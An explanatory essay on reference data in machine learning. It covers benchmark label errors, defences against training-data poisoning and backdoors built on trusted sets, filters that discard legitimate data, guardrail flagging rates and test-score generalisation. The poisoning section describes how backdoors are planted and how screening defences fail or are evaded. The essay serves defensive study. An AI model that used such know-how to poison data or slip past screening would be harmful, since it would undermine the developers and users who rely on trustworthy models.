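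Language-model benchmarks have similar error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on an Arabic counterpart to about 96%. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports that language models judged 221 of 4,308 answers (5.1%) in a group of English question sets to be wrong. The rate was 13.4% in a set where many answers were underspecified or had changed over time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) observes that such mistakes last because publishers rarely revisit labels after release and later benchmarks copy them.

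A 5% error rate in the labels matters more as systems improve. In the stop-sign example, a system that is right 80% of the time disagrees with the labels on 23% of images, and the label is wrong in about one in six of those disagreements. For a system that is right 98% of the time, the label is wrong in nearly three-quarters of them. For the same reason, collecting the items that models fail, a common way to build a harder benchmark, also collects label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this for image benchmarks.

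In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed only 19 to the model, 194 to a defective question or reference answer, and 95 to a grader rejecting a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. People can estimate and correct for a grader's mistakes by checking a sample.

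Corrected scores can mislead when reviewers check only the questions a model got wrong. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers removed 86 of 202 questions. But they had reviewed only questions that the model had failed in earlier runs. If it failed those 86 again, removing them would alone raise its score to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, on condensed-matter theory, offers a better comparison because the reviewers examined all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

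An audit that starts from disagreements between models and the reference answers misses any error they share. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 items, and human reviewers changed 211 of the labels. With the new labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers on those 211 items and lost 5. The reviewers made the final decisions, but they reconsidered only the labels that the models had flagged.

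Even leading specialists make mistakes in answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored just under 90%, according to *AI giải đúng 49/50 bài toán*, a report by the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ. When the organisers and the contributing physicists examined the model's supposed mistakes, they found subtle errors in several of the human solutions. After the physicists corrected these, the model's answers to those problems proved right, and its score rose to 49 out of 50.

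A one-sided check is less worrying here than in a multiple-choice test, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. To match a wrong key, the model would have to make the same mistake as the physicist. That could happen, since some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems. The organisers also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, and they now accept more than one answer to each.

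### When experts disagree

Correcting a reference answer assumes that a right answer exists. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. One language model judged 191 of the recorded choices to be wrong. At least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a choice wrong, so the number of errors found depends heavily on which model is used.

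Annotators can disagree because someone was careless or lacked expertise, but also because a sentence is ambiguous or people value different things. Högberg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Barbara Plank, a language processing researcher, to keep this variation instead of replacing it with a majority vote. Suppose ten annotators judge "The meal was fine", and six call it neutral, three positive and one negative. A majority vote records "neutral". A system that gives neutral a probability of 100% and one that gives neutral 60%, positive 30% and negative 10% would then both count as right. If the developers keep all the votes, they can score each system by how far its probabilities are from the annotators' shares. One measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.4 for the first system and 0 for the second.

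This costs more, because every item needs several annotators, and it preserves careless errors along with real disagreement. It is better suited to questions like whether a meal review is positive, which may have no answer beyond what readers think. A tumour is either malignant or not, however much radiologists disagree, so a biopsy is still the better ground truth, although the spread of their answers helps to find doubtful cases.

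Högberg and colleagues also want developers to build several ground truths for the same task and compare the results. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types was 74% accurate, and one trained on five broader types was 92% accurate. Neither set of labels is wrong, and the choice between them depends on which distinctions matter for landing a rover. The hospital could similarly have scored its bone-age tool against each atlas separately. If the scores had differed greatly, the managers would have known that the choice of atlas was part of the problem.

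## Screening training data for poisoning against a trusted set

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike most wrong labels. An attacker may change a label, or alter a photograph slightly and leave its label alone. Some attackers want to make the whole model worse. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, so the model still does well in ordinary tests.

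Many defences against poisoning start from a trusted set, a collection of examples that someone has verified as untampered. Researchers also call it a base set, a root dataset or an auxiliary dataset. A defender can compare new training data with it, or use it to repair a model already trained on poisoned data. Like other reference data, a trusted set can contain errors, in this case undetected poison, or it can be clean but unlike the data the defender wants to keep.

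### The region of acceptable records

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe sanitisation formally. The defender has a set of clean records, *D_c*, mixed with a set of poisoned ones, *D_p*, and can't tell which are which. The defender therefore defines a region *F* of acceptable records, the "feasible set", discards everything outside it, and trains on what remains:

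*chosen parameters = the θ that minimises Σ loss(θ; x, y), summed over the records (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F*

The loss measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* fits a record with input *x* and label *y*. One of the regions studied is a sphere around each category's average record, with a cut-off distance that the defender chooses.

With only one measurement, the sphere becomes an interval. Suppose the developers of the road-sign reader measure the brightness of their reference images and find a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If they accept any image whose brightness is within three standard deviations of the mean, *F* runs from 4 to 16.

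```
  0     2     4     6     8     10    12    14    16    18
--------N-----[====================T==============]--------

N = genuine night image, brightness 2: rejected
T = tampered day image, brightness 11: accepted
```

The night image is four standard deviations below the mean because the reference data contains so few night images. The tampering barely changed the other image's brightness, so that image is only half a standard deviation above the mean. Moving the cut-off can't fix both errors. If brightness follows a bell curve, a rule strict enough to exclude the tampered image would also reject about 62% of genuine images.

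Adding night images to the reference data lets them pass the three-deviation rule, but it also widens the range of brightness the rule accepts. If night images make up 40% of the reference data, with a mean brightness of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined mean is 6.8 and the combined standard deviation is about 4.3. The rule then accepts everything from 0 to nearly 20, including a tampered image at 18 that it would have rejected before. Developers can avoid this by using separate intervals for night and day, provided they have enough night images to set the night interval.

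*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains the argument for filtering. Poison that looks just like clean data won't change the model much, the argument goes, so an attacker has to use records that look different. How well filtering works depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter that was given the true centre of each category. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, or dogs from fish, test error never rose above 4%, even with added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. But poison equal to only 3% raised the error from 12% to 23% when the task was to judge whether IMDB reviews were positive. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gave an attacker much more room to create poison that the filter would accept.

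Real defenders don't know the true centres. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centres from the contaminated data instead, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poison had moved the centres. The main reason for having a trusted set is that an attacker can't move centres calculated from untouched data. But with 5% poison or less, the digits and the dog and fish photographs were safe even without a trusted set.

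The paper's guarantees also assume that the filter doesn't remove important clean records. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable if the filter is not too aggressive, but it would be false for a fleet whose filter discards night images.

Attacks designed against a particular filter can often evade it, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research.

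### When the trusted set contains poison

Researchers usually test these defences with a perfectly clean trusted set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how five of them perform when the trusted set contains some poisoned data. The table shows each defence's result with a clean set and with a contaminated one, alongside the result of guessing or having no defence.

| Defence and task | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean trusted set | Poison in the set | Contaminated trusted set |
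|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | Share caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: find backdoored models | AUC | 0.50 | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
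| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

One bad image in 100 made the frequency detector far worse than guessing. The other defences were less fragile. Zeng and colleagues summarise their results as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison, but the table shows this only for I-BAU. Neural Cleanse had 3% poison, and MW-Net, with a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, was still 12 points more accurate than ordinary training.

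Even so, 1% is a demanding standard. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a defender who picks 100 records at random has a 63% chance of picking at least one poisoned record. Zeng and colleagues tried random selection with datasets that were 5% poisoned. The frequency detector caught 0.2% to 53% of poisoned images, depending on the attack, compared with 89% to 100% when it had a clean set.

One way to screen the trusted set is to have people inspect it. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs. Each set contained 10% poison from a different attack, and three annotators inspected it. They caught about 92% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong and about 89% when both the label and the image had changed, but missed over 86% when only the image had changed. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images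 as poisoned. At these rates, removing the flagged images would reduce the contamination from image-only attacks from 10% to roughly 9.5%.

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of images only 32 pixels across, and people might do better with larger ones. The result is still a problem for any team that describes its trusted set as "manually verified", because manual checks, though good at finding wrong labels, were close to useless against subtle changes to the image in this test.

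Zeng and colleagues also tested five existing automated methods that rank images by how unusual they look and keep the most ordinary ones. None was reliably accurate, and several sometimes did worse than picking at random. Their own method, also called META-SIFT, tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part predicts the other as badly as possible, based on the idea that clean images are a poor guide to poisoned ones. It selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 without a single poisoned one under all 12 attacks they tried, and with these images the frequency detector again caught 89% to 100% of poison. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) similarly reports that clean images extracted from a contaminated dataset can work as well in a defence as a separate trusted set.

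These methods may keep poisoned data out of the trusted set but make the set less representative. A model trained on ordinary daytime images does poorly on snow images as well as poisoned ones, so a method like META-SIFT could easily leave genuine snow images out of the trusted set. META-SIFT picks the same number of images from each category, but that would balance only the types of sign, not the weather conditions.

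### When the trusted set is clean but unrepresentative

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the harm an unbalanced set does. Its defence, also called SAGE, uses a small set of verified images, some clean and some poisoned. The default set of 22 has two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten categories and two confirmed poisons. A neural network trained on a different collection converts each image into a list of numbers, so that SAGE can measure how similar two images are. Each training image's score is the share of poisons among the verified images, weighted by their similarity to it. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

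The researchers compared verified sets whose clean images were balanced across the categories with sets whose clean images they had drawn at random.

| Clean part of the verified set | Verified poisons needed to find most of the poison | Clean images wrongly removed, out of about 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced across categories | 2 | 180–220 |
| Drawn at random | About 5 | 1,500–2,200 |

Screening with the random sets lost more clean images, even when it detected less of the poison. In the paper's main tests, screening with the balanced sets lost roughly 270 to 505 clean images, more than it did here, so the advantage of balance may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

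The random sets were fair samples, but they were too small to reliably cover every category. A random draw of 20 images from ten equally common categories misses 1.2 categories on average, leaving SAGE with no clean images from the missing categories to use for comparison. A trusted set can therefore have a coverage gap purely by chance, which matters because defenders keep these sets small to save on verification. The experiment can't show whether a trusted set should cover every kind of input equally or match the proportions in the data, because CIFAR-10's categories are all the same size.

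Similar results come from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the changes to its parameters. The server can't inspect the data, so it needs another way to spot a malicious participant. In a method called FLTrust, the server trains on its own small trusted set and gives each participant a trust score of

*max(0, cos(g, r))*

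where *g* is the participant's change and *r* is the server's. The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, in which case the server ignores the participant. If each of the fleet's depots trained on its own images, a server without snow images might give too little weight to a mountain depot that was teaching the model about snow.

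*FLTrust* (2020), which introduced the method, found that 100 trusted examples were enough, but only if they didn't differ too much from the participants' data. *XFED* (2026) reports that when more of the trusted set comes from a single category, the model becomes less accurate and easier to attack. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests a coverage gap using a related method that corrects participants' changes instead of ignoring them. Removing three categories from the trusted set, but not from the participants' data, lowered accuracy. It was still higher than FLTrust's accuracy with a complete trusted set, so a good method can make up for some of the gap. Another remedy is to judge participants within groups that have similar data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) reports that this improved on FLTrust by over 50% in some CIFAR-10 tests.

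For repairing a model that already has a backdoor, the evidence is more mixed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods against seven attacks, using clean trusted sets from several sources. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the trusted images. These are the results for fine-tuning against one attack on CIFAR-10:

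| Source of the trusted images | Accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original collection | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| Changed in brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| Made by a generative model | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| Taken from another collection, ImageNet | 76.42% | 1.67% |

The ImageNet pictures removed the backdoor about as well as the original ones but lowered accuracy by 12 points. They lowered it by 3.5 to 12.3 points across all six repair methods with published figures for this attack. Methods that change the model less generally lost less accuracy.

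Against some other attacks, unfamiliar images worked better. Fine-tuning on clean images from the model's training data often failed to remove one type of backdoor, while new images did more to weaken it. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data moves the model's parameters further from their poisoned values, which would also explain why the model loses some of what it correctly learned. The effect was inconsistent, and new images sometimes gave worse results against attacks that familiar images already handled well. So the most representative trusted set is the safest choice for keeping the model accurate, but it isn't always the best one for removing a backdoor.

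Wei and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They adjusted each trusted image slightly until the poisoned model recognised it more confidently, then fine-tuned on the adjusted images. With the ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose from 76.42% to 85.06%.

### Defences that need no trusted set

Because trusted sets are hard to get right, a defender might prefer a method that doesn't need one. According to Cinà and colleagues, only a few methods for sanitising training data need separate clean data, and methods that make the training process more robust need none. But the methods that don't need clean data each rely on some other assumption.

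*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that outlier methods assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones. Its own method, EPIC, instead drops images whose effect on the model during training would be unlike that of the others. Another method, Deep k-NN, flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among similar images, so it relies on the training labels being right.

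Han and colleagues compared SAGE with these methods on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned. The table gives average results for one attack at medium strength. Attack success is the share of 20 trials in which the model made the mistake the attacker intended.

| Defence | What it relies on | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
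| None | – | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 22 verified images | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | Correct labels | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| META-SIFT | Clean data being a poor guide to poison | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | Poison having an unusual effect on training | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE but removed 40% of the dataset. Of the images it removed, 60 were poisoned, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 200, so EPIC must have weakened the attack in some way other than by finding the poison. The test was a little unfair to META-SIFT, because Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, whereas its designers built it to choose clean ones. The accuracy figures also call for some caution, because the model lost almost five points when Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, and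 so small a removal can hardly explain that loss.

SAGE's advantage was smaller in other tests. When the developers adapted an existing model instead of training a new one, EPIC removed over 9,000 images and still left the model slightly more accurate than SAGE did. With SAGE, four backdoor attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time. Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, two outlier methods that need no trusted set, reduced the success rate of one of these attacks below SAGE's 13%, but their models were 2.4 to 2.6 points less accurate.

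SAGE also needs a couple of confirmed poisons from the attack at hand, which most defenders don't have, and it assumes that these resemble the rest of the poison. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean images is poisoned, which the inspection study by Zeng and colleagues suggests could easily happen.

Defences that don't use a trusted set can also remove unusual genuine records. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang et al., 2025) tested one such defence, EPIC, on photographs of faces that a model had to sort into blond and not blond. Blond men were rare in the data, and EPIC removed them at about the same rate as the poison. The model's accuracy on the group it found hardest was 40.5% with EPIC running normally, and 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIC from removing under-represented images. In both cases the attack almost never worked and overall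 accuracy was about 94%, so these two usual measures would not have revealed the loss.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences with a trusted set to have the same fault, because a set of 10 to 1,000 typical images is unlikely to contain enough unusual ones. They suggest, but didn't test, that a carefully balanced set might avoid this. SAGE's results with balanced categories are consistent with that suggestion. If they are right, a trusted set has an advantage over an outlier method, because a defender who knows about night driving can add night images to the set.

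Robust training, which includes the voting methods that NIST describes, keeps all the data but limits how much any small group of records can affect the model. It assumes that poison makes up only a small part of the data and that the defender controls the training. It can also limit the effect of 50 genuine night images, because they too are a small group of records. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that such methods in federated learning also made models worse for under-represented groups.

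Provenance records document where data came from and who has handled it, so checking them doesn't depend on what normal data looks like. A snow image passes if it came from one of the fleet's own cameras. This check assumes that the source was trustworthy and that nobody tampered with the image before the first entry in the record. That assumption is fairly safe for a company's own cameras, which makes their images good candidates for a trusted set, but it is much less safe for data from the web. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images and captions. Provenance records could have listed the correct web address for each of those roughly 40,000 images even if an attacker controlled them.

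## Data filters that discard legitimate inputs

Developers also clean data to remove faults that no attacker caused, such as web pages that are error messages or photographs of road signs that are too blurred to read. This usually helps, but, as with screening for poisoned data, the cleaning program may also remove or alter genuine records that don't fit its description of normal data.

| Cleaning step | Source of the description | Legitimate input at risk |
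|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Texts or images that developers chose as good examples | Informal writing |
| Blocklist | A list of unwanted words | Medical advice about sex |
| Outlier removal | The average and spread of the reference data | A photograph taken at night |
| Scaling or clipping | The lowest and highest values in the reference data | A photograph with unusual glare |

### The C4 blocklist

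The best-known measurements of this kind of loss come from C4, a collection of English web text used to train several early language models. Its builders started with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word on a blocklist. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

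Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed documents were longer on average, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The losses also varied greatly by dialect:

| Dialect assigned to the document | Share removed by the blocklist |
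|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read a small sample of the removed documents and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest of the sample was the kind of content the builders wanted to remove.

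### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores each document by comparing it with texts developers chose as good examples. OpenAI used one to select web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The good examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and the classifier learned to distinguish them from random pages in Common Crawl.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. In an analysis of 968 schools, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of about one point on a 100-point scale, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together,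 the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The "quality" scores mostly measured how similar an article was to the chosen examples in subject and style. They didn't measure accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores.

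Similarity isn't quite what these classifiers measure, though. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference records and records from the pool to be filtered, gives a record *x* the score

*s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))*

where *p_ref* and *p_pool* are how common such a record is in the reference data and in the pool. A record therefore scores badly if it is much more common in the pool than in the reference data. Suppose the road-sign developers use their 1,000 reference images to filter new images from the lorries, and the classifier can recognise only the driving conditions.

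| Condition | Share of reference data | Share of new images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 57% | 0.63 |
| Night | 5% | 38% | 0.12 |
| Snow | 0% | 5% | 0 |

If the developers keep the top-scoring half, they will have only daytime images, even though their reference data includes 50 night images. Similarly, Nait Saada and colleagues found that as they filtered text more strictly, the resulting models got worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth of the reference texts themselves.

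In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 collections of training text. African American English, which they call African American Language, made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in 11 of them. The share was even lower in the twelfth, a deliberately strict collection of educational text. They also tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and White-aligned English, each rated at least 80% likely to be in that dialect by a classifier. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores, which would make them more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference source doesn't always put this dialect at a disadvantage.

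The comparison has two weaknesses. The African American English documents were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter gave shorter articles lower scores. The dialect labels are also doubtful. Three native speakers checked documents from C4 and found features of African American English in only 31% of those the classifier had rated 80–90% likely to be in the dialect, and in 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% may partly reflect the removal of such documents.

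*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, warns that common filters remove text in low-resource languages, partly because language detectors often fail to recognise them. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that a widely used quality filter probably keeps too little text related to programming. Models trained on the text it selected were worse at predicting code.

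### Why later tests miss the loss

Suppose the road-sign developers collect 10,000 new images, 400 of which show snow. A filter drops the 500 images least like its reference data, including all 400 snow images. The developers then split the remaining 9,500 into training, validation and test sets. None of the test images shows snow, so no test score can reveal the deletion.

This is one form of leakage, a family of machine-learning errors that tend to make test results too optimistic. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists a test set that doesn't come from the distribution of interest as one type. The usual advice, which *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats, is to split the data first and then calculate every cleaning rule from the training part alone. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls failing to do this "cleaning leakage"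 or "normalization leakage", depending on the step.

Normalising data before splitting it seems to matter little. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, found that it changed the AUC by less than 0.005. But normalisation keeps every record, so this result can't be extended to a filter that deletes a whole stratum. Even if developers split the data first, running the same filter over the test set removes the stratum there too.

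A separately collected test can also miss the loss if it has the same gaps as the filtered data. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions. They trained some models only on images with English captions, which is a common way to filter data, and others on images from the whole world with the captions translated into English. All the models trained on the same number of examples.

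| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mostly Western photographs | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a mostly Western photograph | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |

The filter improved the model on Western photographs, but a team that used only the first two tests, as many do, would conclude that it had improved the model in general. Pouget and colleagues also avoided most of the trade-off by training first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data.

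The road-sign developers can fix this by setting aside a random sample before any filtering and leaving it unfiltered. A sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 images would contain about 40 snow images. If the system misread 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in snow would run from about 35% to 65%. That range is imprecise but would be enough to show a serious problem. Annotators can mark hopelessly blurred images as unreadable instead of deleting them.

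The developers should also report how much of each stratum the filter kept. If the 100 other images it dropped were all night images, the report might look like this:

| Condition | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 7,100 | 7,100 | 100% |
| Night | 2,500 | 2,400 | 96% |
| Snow | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The problem doesn't show in the total. Filling in the other rows requires knowing the conditions in each image, which could mean a lot of labelling. A quicker first step is to look at 50 rejected images chosen at random, about 40 of which would show snow.

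In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) used this measure, which they call the pass rate, to audit a filter for image datasets. The filter keeps the 30% of images whose captions fit them best, as scored by a model trained on English captions. English captions had a pass rate of 48%. They made up 36% of the unfiltered data, so their share of the filtered data must have been about 57%.

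Even small differences in pass rates can matter, because they multiply existing imbalances. In a sample of images showing one face, software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female. The pass rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher for the male images, but after filtering there were 63.9% more male images than female ones. Pass rates don't explain why a group loses more data, since websites that show one group more often may have worse captions.

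### Input checks at run time

Some systems also filter inputs while in use. An input check compares each new input with a description of normal data and rejects it if the two differ too much. Suppose engineers set the road-sign system's check to accept 99% of the 1,000 reference images, and the ten it rejects are all night images. Those ten are a fifth of the night images in the reference data, and night images make up 38% of operational inputs, so the check would reject about 7.6% of operational inputs for being too dark, compared with the 1% the engineers might expect. If it also rejected all the snow images, the total would be 12.6%.

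Rejection may be the right response if the model can't read signs in snow, since no reading is often safer than a wrong one. Engineers who save the rejected images will also soon have the snow images that their reference data lacks.

Other systems alter unusual inputs instead of rejecting them, which is harder to notice. For example, a program may clip every pixel's brightness to the range found in the reference data. If that range is 4 to 16, and the digits in a night photograph have a brightness of 1 and the background 3, clipping raises both to 4. The number disappears, and the model has to guess from the shape of the sign. Any later check that brightness is within the range will pass. Min-max scaling, which calculates (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) with the same limits, keeps the digits distinct but gives them a value of −0.25, while all the reference data scales to between 0 and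 1. The model may handle values outside that range badly.

Chatbots have input checks too. Developers often use a second model, called a guardrail, to detect harmful messages. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. These are the shares that each one flagged as unsafe, among sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged:

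| Guardrail | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The sentences in the two groups may differ in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that the guardrails were wrong. Two annotators therefore judged 500 sentences, and would have kept 91.3% of the content the guardrails flagged. This figure doesn't measure the rate of false alarms in a real chatbot, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. They also asked whether to remove a document from a collection, not whether a chatbot should refuse a message. Finally, the sentences came from web pages, which may differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot.

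### The case for filtering

Filtering remains standard practice because it often produces better models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on web text and found that stricter filtering generally improved their accuracy on school science questions. In one experiment, accuracy was 50.1% for a model trained on the best-scoring 20% of the text and 53.8% for one trained on a second, much stricter selection. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on a small, high-quality selection of German text consistently worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered one. The C4 blocklist was also partly effective, since Deas and colleagues found a smaller share of inappropriate text among the African American English documents it left in.

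The benefit depends on the filter. Nait Saada and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they filtered too strictly using mathematical web pages as the reference, and they recommend using filters mainly to remove bad data rather than to select only the very best. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large collection of images and text, reports that removing examples with low quality scores generally didn't help. These studies measured benefits mainly on standard benchmarks, which may lack the same inputs that a filter removes, as in the experiment with English captions. Developers can restore what a filter loses. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification* reports its best overall results from adding separately selected code to the filtered web text.

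Cleaning data without a reference might avoid these problems. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, tested this in August with financial, medical and radiation-monitoring records. He planted 30 to 33 errors in each dataset, along with five values that were unusual but valid, and used seven cleaning systems to find and repair the errors. One was an ordinary statistical program, and the other six used a language model with different sets of tools. Three repeats and further runs on the original data brought the total to 126 runs.

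The statistical program did best at finding errors. It found 48% of them, and 69% of the problems it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.561, compared with 0.421 for the best system with a language model. Only one system ever proposed the right value for a repair, and its average success rate was 2.8%.

The study provides less evidence about whether the systems protected unusual but valid values. Several scored zero on this measure, but it counted only values that a system had reported as possible errors, so a zero may mean that the system detected none. The language model, gpt-oss-20b, was also small and received at most ten sample records at a time. A stronger model with more context would probably find more errors, but it might still be unable to tell from the records alone whether a radiation spike was real or came from a faulty sensor. The system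 with the most safeguards made no harmful changes to the data with planted errors, but only because it made no repairs.

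## What a test score says about performance elsewhere

The road-sign reader misread 2.9% of its 1,000 reference images, and its developers want to conclude that it will misread about 2.9% of signs on the road. Developers draw such conclusions so routinely that they may not notice they are relying on an assumption.

### The assumption behind a held-out score

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the reasoning formally. Let *f* be a model, *x* an input and *y* its correct answer. Developers want to know the

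*true error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a random example (x, y) from the distribution of interest*

They can't check every possible example, so they calculate the

*test error = the number of test examples for which f(x) ≠ y, divided by the size of the test set*

and assume that the two are close. This is reasonable if the test set is a random sample from the distribution of interest and nobody has tuned the model to it. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval then extends at most about one percentage point either side of the test result.

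A random split of one collection satisfies this assumption for P but not necessarily for Q. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states that a small test error is a guarantee only for new samples from exactly the same distribution. The road-sign reader made 29 mistakes in 1,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4% for its error rate, well below the 8.7% to 13.7% error rate on the road.

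Even for P, the interval is too narrow if the test images aren't independent. Consecutive frames from one lorry's camera show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 frames from ten journeys contain much less information than 1,000 separate photographs. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured this effect in videos of operations. They calculated confidence intervals first as if every frame were independent, then again accounting for the similarity between frames from the same operation. The second set of intervals was 2.3 times as wide for outlining instruments and 13.3 times as wide for recognising surgical actions.

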